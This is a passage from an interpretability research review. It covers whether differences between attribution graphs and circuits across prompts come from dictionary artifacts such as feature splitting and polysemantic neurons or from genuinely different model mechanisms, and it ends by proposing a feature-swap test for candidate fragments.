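| Dictionary features | 78 | 54 | 0 |
| The shared neuron | 132 | 0 | 144 |

The dictionary makes one kind of question look like several mechanisms. The neuron's false match, which makes two mechanisms look like one, is probably harder to notice. Each "country" fragment has a breadth score of only 0.016 over the 24 prompts, so a researcher might wonder why no general feature turned up. The neuron has the maximum score of 1, so it looks like the most general unit in the model.

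Merging the graphs makes this worse. The neuron receives input from "France" on some prompts and "iron" on others, and it drives "say a capital" on some and "say a symbol" on others. The merged graph therefore contains a path from "France" to "say a symbol" that isn't in any single prompt's graph. Requiring whole edges to match would remove many of these errors, but only if the neurons at the other end have clearer meanings.

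Real circuits contain neurons that would cause false matches between prompts. Arora and colleagues removed twelve by hand because they were active in every dataset and at many token positions. In a task where the model inferred a user's gender, seven of the twelve had average attributions of roughly 3–14%, so an overlap score weighted by influence would have made unrelated prompts look similar. But six of the seven almost always scored lower for non-binary users than for others, so removing such neurons may also discard information about the answer.

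Some false matches are easy to avoid. A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the neuron writes in opposite directions in the two cases. On the addition problems, neuron 9154 in layer 28 supported sums ending in 7 when its activation was positive and sums ending in 8 when it was negative. Matching by neuron number alone would treat these two roles as the same node. Arora and colleagues separate them by labeling each neuron with the sign of its activation.

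But the sign can separate only two roles. Neuron 3964 in layer 20 supported both sums ending in 6 and sums ending in 7 with the same sign. "Ends in 6 or 7" may be a sensible concept, but it would still group problems with different answers.

Strong activations are more reliable than weak ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gave a language model ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked it which unit a further passage activated. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. Matching only strongly active neurons should therefore reduce false matches, but it would miss cases where a neuron contributes weakly.

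### Why groups of neurons may still be needed

Arora and colleagues argue that learned features have serious faults too, including splitting, absorption and reconstruction error, and that researchers should exhaust the neuron basis before assuming they need another. They do not claim that every neuron has one meaning. Their argument for using neurons as a baseline is reasonable, but the false matches remain.

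*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that splitting and absorption did not appear by default in its transcoders. If that is common, dictionaries cause fewer missed matches than the SAE results suggest. However, features that closely copied a neuron typically fired only about a third as often as the neuron did. These features might leave out the neuron's unrelated uses, which would help with matching, or they might cover only part of a real concept.

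Some concepts have no neuron of their own. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active, and each also responded to other things. If each responded to five concepts and "red" were the only one they shared, matching on any one neuron would confuse "red" with four other concepts, while requiring all three would identify it correctly. Transcoder features at the same layer combined two to four neurons and included clean features for "red".

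A test on 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", gives a similar result. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, a classifier using one neuron had an average AUROC of 0.85–0.89, and one using a single transcoder feature reached 0.96–0.99. A classifier using eight neurons reached 0.98–0.99, so the neurons contain the information, but mostly in combination. The best transcoder feature for a phrase had that phrase in its top passage 75.6% of the time, and the best neuron never did.

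Newer architectures may narrow this gap. Arora and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models are sparse by design, because they send each token through only a few of many small MLPs. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the best neuron's top passage contained the phrase about 20% of the time. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes the more drastic approach of training models with most of their weights set to zero. These models' circuits often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts, but the extra sparsity makes the models less capable.

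In ordinary models, neurons must also be grouped to make circuits readable. The neuron circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other state capitals, much as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had found with learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only the "state" group had no effect on the top answer, and no one could have predicted this from the neurons' descriptions. The researchers list better clustering as a main need and later addressed it with ADAG.

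Neurons are easier to group than the fragments of a split feature in one respect. The neurons that jointly represent "red" are active at the same time, so co-activation can connect them, which it can't do for the fragments. But each of those neurons also belongs to other combinations, and a method that assigns every neuron to exactly one group would have to ignore most of these combinations.

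## Whether graphs differ because the model computes differently

If a model really uses different mechanisms on two prompts, their graphs should differ, and merging the nodes would hide that difference. The remedies so far treat a mismatch as a fault in the nodes. The "during" test suggests that dictionaries cause some of the variation, but it can't measure how much. To find out whether the mechanisms themselves vary, researchers have compared circuits built from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which a dictionary can't split.

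### Several mechanisms within one task

The usual way to find a circuit is to collect examples of a task, score every connection in the model on each example, average the scores and keep the highest-scoring connections. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that this returns a single circuit even if the model handles the examples differently.

To see how much this can hide, the researchers mixed addition with entity binding, two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles differently. In entity binding, the model reads "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what box D contains. Each circuit kept 5% of the model's edges. The table gives each circuit's faithfulness, where 1 is a perfect score.

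| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is mostly the two separate circuits put together, although it looks like a general mechanism for both tasks. Of its edges, 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. High faithfulness on pooled examples is therefore no evidence that a circuit is input-general. The same must apply to a circuit made by merging attribution graphs.

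The researchers then looked for separate mechanisms within a task. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. Some failures were large: in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Others may be small, because a failure only had to exceed the sampling noise in the test examples.

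The overlap between circuits was a weak predictor of whether they would transfer. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. The seven pairs that failed in both directions had a lower median, 0.45.

Researchers often don't know in advance which prompts belong together. The proposed solution is to group the examples first and find a circuit for each group. For each example, the method lists the smallest set of edges that carries 99% of the total attribution. It then compresses each list to 20 numbers and groups the examples with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. In all seven pairs that failed both ways, this mostly put the two variants in different clusters. In four of the seven, the circuits found for different clusters also worked on different variants, compared with two of the seven when the researchers split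 the examples at random. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting.

Applying this clustering directly to dictionary features would be a mistake. If a dictionary splits "country" by continent, prompts about France and Kenya have different features and would probably land in different clusters even if the model treats them identically. Golimblevskaia and colleagues' clustering of inputs by shared features has the same weakness. Showing that the model itself computes differently requires grouping prompts by units such as attention heads or neurons.

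### Families of prompts

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked for such groups in a task called indirect object identification. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and should continue with "Mary". This is an ABBA prompt because the answer is the first of the two names. A BABA prompt would begin "When John and Mary", so the answer would be the second.

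Their method traces why each attention head attends where it does. A head compares the residual-stream vectors at two positions, $x_d$ and $x_s$, through a fixed matrix $\Omega$, which can be broken down into pairs of directions:

$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k (x_d^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_s)$$

For every direction, the researchers calculate what each earlier component contributed. They then remove the contributions with the largest estimated effect, one at a time, until the head's attention to that position drops below a threshold. The removed contributions are the *signals* that made the head attend there. Working backwards from head to head gives a circuit for a single prompt.

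Franco and colleagues look for families of prompts by treating each circuit as a set of connections, each labelled with the direction it uses. They calculate the Jaccard distance between every pair of circuits and repeatedly merge the closest groups. In GPT-2 Small, the prompts separated cleanly into ABBA and BABA, and the 15 different wordings made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, the prompts grouped by wording instead.

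Attention head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small helps to copy the right name in both families, but the signals that reach it point in partly opposite directions, so matching by head would treat two mechanisms as one. On BABA prompts, four earlier heads mark the answer with a signal whose automatic description is "second item in a parallel pair". On ABBA prompts, the answer comes first, so that signal can't work, and the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

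Dictionary training can't have caused this difference, since the directions come from the model's own weights. The descriptions are less certain, because language models wrote and judged them, and only 63% of the GPT-2 Small signals had a description that passed a statistical test against random text. Franco and colleagues also didn't test whether a circuit from one family would work on the other.

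Their results in several languages are harder to interpret. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same components but often different signals. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, and more closely related languages had more similar circuits. The model might identify the name differently in each language, or it might identify it the same way using signals that carry a language-specific part, much as the fragments of "country" could each carry information about a continent.

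### Different circuits that do the same work

Circuits can also differ without any change in the task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for several circuits that each perform indirect object identification. An optimiser chooses which edges to keep, and all the others contribute zero. After finding one circuit $R$, the researchers search again with an added penalty for reusing its edges:

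$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

where $E$ is the set of all edges and $\sigma(l_e)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the optimiser favours keeping edge $e$.

This gave two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each of which ranked the correct name higher every time. They shared 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. Circuits found without the penalty were also unstable. When the researchers changed only the names in the prompts, one standard method selected different edges. Another method's circuits depended on the order in which it visited the attention heads.

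The two circuits may be less independent than their overlap suggests. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance. The remaining model still contained 93% of the second circuit, which had perfect accuracy by itself. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial to both circuits or the thousands of other edges interfere with the second one.

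Twenty searches produced twenty circuits with only 11 edges in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. A circuit of just those 11 edges was over 90% accurate, and three of them were enough for 86.7%. When the researchers excluded those three edges, they could no longer find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task.

They found accurate circuits without the three edges when they treated ABBA and BABA prompts as separate tasks, and they conclude that no edge is indispensable. But the separate tasks are easier. On ABBA prompts alone, a circuit can get every answer right by always picking the first name, without identifying who received the bottle. The experiment shows that many small parts of a model can each be sufficient for a task, but not that the model normally uses each of them.

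### One mechanism behind 75 circuits

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested more directly whether different circuits perform different computations. In their main task, copying, the model reads a sequence of unrelated words that contains A B C D and should continue with D when A B C appears again. They used words from a different band of training-data frequency in each of four conditions, and a natural mixture in a fifth, control condition. The copying rule is the same in every condition. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

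The circuits initially appear specialised. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, only 27% of a circuit's edges appeared in all five conditions, compared with 74% in the smallest model. Average overlap was also slightly higher between circuits from the same band (0.385) than between circuits from different bands (0.366).

In use, the differences mattered very little. Circuits from Pythia-1.4B were 88% accurate on the band they came from and 86% accurate on the others, and the gap was no more than about three percentage points in any model. Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization*. To measure it, they add the edges specific to band $b$ to the edges that all conditions share, and compare the gain in accuracy on other bands with the gain on $b$ itself:

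$$TE(b) = \frac{\text{average gain on the other bands}}{\text{gain on band } b}$$

This *transfer efficiency* ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest.

The figure may overstate how much the band-specific edges help. In all five models, the gain on band $b$ equals the full difference in accuracy between the shared edges and the complete circuit. That suggests the added set contained every edge outside the universal core, including those found in three or four conditions, which would help on other bands. Edges found in only one condition gave no accuracy by themselves, and only 1–2% of them appeared in all three repeat extractions. The accuracy of whole circuits on other bands is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how the edges are classified.

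The researchers also found a core of edges shared across most conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, edges present in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuit's accuracy. Edges present in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. Keeping the edges found in a majority of conditions therefore worked much better than keeping only those found in all five, although it could still miss the fragments of a split concept.

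The interchange tests replaced the residual stream at the final position with the one from another prompt and checked whether the model gave the other prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. However, three of the five models gave their best result at the last layer, where the answer is nearly complete. Two different mechanisms could pass this test if they wrote their answers in the same form, so the test shows that the results are interchangeable but is weaker evidence of how the model reached them.

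As a positive control, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, chosen by the first token of the prompt. Under one rule the model copies an answer from the prompt, and under the other it recalls an answer from a memorised table. They confirmed that six of the models used different parts for each rule, since removing attention heads in the later layers disrupted copying but not recall, and removing MLPs did the reverse. They then ran the same analysis on these six models.

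| | Same rule, repeat extraction | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap between circuits | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Circuit accuracy | 0.999 | 0.577 |

Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so the analysis can detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct. It might miss subtler ones, such as two routes that use the same attention heads in different ways. In a smaller follow-up on subject–verb agreement, edges again transferred well between frequency bands, at 94–99%.

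Makou and colleagues studied circuits whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, not the features inside them, so their study bears on feature splitting only by analogy. Four "country" features in one transcoder would all belong to a single MLP node, and the circuits would look the same whichever of them was active. The stable core in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* consists of features, but the evidence for it comes from recurrence rather than transfer tests.

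Coarse nodes may also make mechanisms look too similar. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits of heads and MLP blocks for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 with one attribution method. Removing one task's circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Makou and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only the selected edges rather than all of a selected component's outgoing edges. When they kept all the outgoing edges, the accuracy of the universal core in Pythia-1.4B rose by 85 percentage points.

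The two groups of studies are compatible because they changed different things. Moving the answer from the first name to the second, or from the first object to the eighth, can change what a model has to work out, whereas replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change the copying rule. Questions about capitals in Europe and Africa seem closer to the second case, but a model might recall famous capitals directly and reach obscure ones in two steps. Settling this requires an experiment on the features in question, since SAEs don't find one canonical set of features that a closer look at the dictionary could reveal.

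### A test for two candidate fragments

No one seems to have published a complete test of whether two features are fragments of one concept. The protocol below combines steps from the studies above with the entity swaps used in probe prompting, and is not an established method. Suppose feature $f$ appears in the graphs for European countries and feature $g$ in the graphs for African ones.

1. Record the activations of both features on both groups of prompts, before any pruning.
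2. On each European prompt, replace the contribution of $f$ with an equally strong contribution from $g$. Do the reverse on the African prompts.
3. Measure the effect on something both groups need, such as a "say a capital" feature.
4. Take the circuit found on European prompts, put $g$ in place of $f$, and test it on African prompts.
5. Repeat these steps with pairs of features whose relationship is already known.

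All the swaps should use the original model, because a local replacement model has frozen attention. If $f$ has activation $a_f$ and output direction $d_f$, the swap is

$$a_f d_f \;\longrightarrow\; a_f \frac{\lVert d_f \rVert}{\lVert d_g \rVert}\, d_g$$

which keeps the length of the contribution the same. It is important to fix the strength in advance. If we search for a strength at which the swap works, we are more likely to find one by luck.

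Let $y$ be the downstream quantity. We measure it on the unchanged prompt, after removing $f$, and after the swap. The share of the lost effect that $g$ restores is then

$$R = \frac{y_{\text{swap}} - y_{\text{removed}}}{y_{\text{original}} - y_{\text{removed}}}$$

A score of 1 means $g$ fully replaces $f$, and 0 means it is no better than no replacement. The measure of the model's output shouldn't depend on the specific answer, because a true fragment might change "Paris" to "Nairobi". A reasonable measure would be the total probability of all capitals compared with that of all country names.

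Suppose $f$ writes $c + e$ and $g$ writes $c + k$, where $c$, $e$ and $k$ are perpendicular unit vectors for "country", "Europe" and "Africa", and "say a capital" reads only $c$. Both outputs have length $\sqrt{2}$, so the swap restores the full effect and $R = 1$. But if $g$ writes $c + 2k$, its output has length $\sqrt{5}$, and scaling it to match the length of $f$'s output gives $R = \sqrt{2}/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.63$. A real fragment can therefore score well below 1 if most of its output is about its own context.

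That is why the known pairs matter. For a known split, we could use the Gemma-2-2B features for words that start with uppercase and lowercase "L", and take the model's spelling of the first letter as the downstream quantity. For a known difference, we could compare capital cities the model recalls with made-up ones it has to copy from earlier in the prompt. As in the two-rule experiment, we would first have to show that removing certain parts of the model disrupts one kind of answer but not the other. Random features of the same length show how high $R$ can get by chance.

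The circuit test in step 4 needs the substitution because $f$ is inactive on African prompts, so a circuit built on $f$ would fail there whether the concept was split or the mechanisms were different. But if we replace every European feature with an African counterpart, we get the circuit for African prompts, and we can't use its success to tell whether the mechanisms are the same. The two groups should use the same phrasing, so that as few other features as possible need replacing.

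### What each result would mean

| Explanation | Activity before pruning | Swap | European circuit on African prompts, with $g$ for $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Each feature fires on its own group | Works in both directions, and each feature brings its own context | Works |
| Absorption | The general feature fires widely but misses the specific feature's inputs | Restores the shared effect, but only the specific feature adds content of its own | Works |
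| Redundancy | Both features fire on both groups | Hard to score, because removing one feature changes little | Works, often even without the substitution |
| Separate mechanisms | Usually each on its own group | About as good as a random feature, or as the known different pair | Fails |

For absorption, the two directions of the swap can give different scores. In the spelling example, the parent feature writes $u$ and the "short" feature writes $u + v$. Replacing "short" with the parent at equal length gives $R = 1.41$ for "say S", and the reverse gives 0.71. Two fragments with unequal amounts of context can produce a similar imbalance, so we also need to look at what else the swap changes. Replacing "short" with the parent removes the input to the features that read $v$ and puts nothing specific in its place, whereas replacing one "country" fragment with another replaces information about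 Africa with information about Europe.

Redundancy means that the model has more than one working route on the same prompt, and pruning or the attribution method keeps different ones. Removing $f$ and $g$ together can detect this. If their joint effect is much larger than the sum of their separate effects, they are probably backing each other up. Two true fragments can't produce this effect, because at least one is already inactive on every prompt. Chen and colleagues give an extreme example with the three edges that could do most of the name task alone. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

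Mixed results are likely. If the swap works but the circuit doesn't transfer, $f$ and $g$ may have the same effect while the rest of the mechanism differs. If the circuit works on African prompts but the reverse test fails, one mechanism may include the other, as in many of the one-way transfers between task variants. Makou and colleagues found that circuits for rarer words transferred better to common words than the reverse, apparently because the rare-word circuits were larger, so the circuits being compared should be the same size.

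### Where the test could mislead

A swap compares what two features do, but not how the model computed them. If the model finds one capital by recall and another in two steps, both routes might end in features that push towards "say a capital", and those features could replace each other perfectly. Interchange tests at the last layer have the same problem. To reduce it, we could swap features as early as possible and check whether the same attention heads and neurons activate $f$ and $g$.

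The test can also miss real fragments. After the swap, a prompt about France still contains the word "France", and other features still represent Europe. This conflict may make the model respond in a way it never would on ordinary text. Real fragments can also score low when $f$ and $g$ are at different layers, because later layers may have used the output of $f$ before $g$ can replace it. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one unless known fragments score well under the same conditions.

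Sudden changes in the dictionary's activations are another source of error. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied SAEs that keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features at each position. In these SAEs, a tiny change in score can make a feature just below the cut-off jump from zero to a substantial activation. On five pairs of SAEs at neighbouring layers, setting one feature to zero changed which features the next SAE selected in 74–89% of cases. When the selection changed, features that entered or left accounted for 73–84% of the total squared change. The figure was 5% for a pair of SAEs without this kind of cut-off.

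If the "say a capital" feature is close to its cut-off, two nearly identical swaps could give very different values of $R$. Measuring the feature's score before the cut-off is applied avoids this. Smaller interventions also help. When Li reduced a feature by 10% instead of removing it, the selection changed in only 19–25% of cases. Feature activations in cross-layer transcoders with JumpReLU thresholds can also jump at the cut-off, though Li did not test these transcoders.

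An accurate account of the downstream features may not describe the model's behaviour. Li's improved graph recalculates which features pass the cut-off. On one pair of SAEs, this reduced the typical error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But on a subject–verb agreement task, it predicted the model's output less accurately than the ordinary graph. The features that started or stopped passing the cut-off implied a larger change than the model made. Two candidate fragments should therefore have similar effects on the model's output as well as on the features that follow them.
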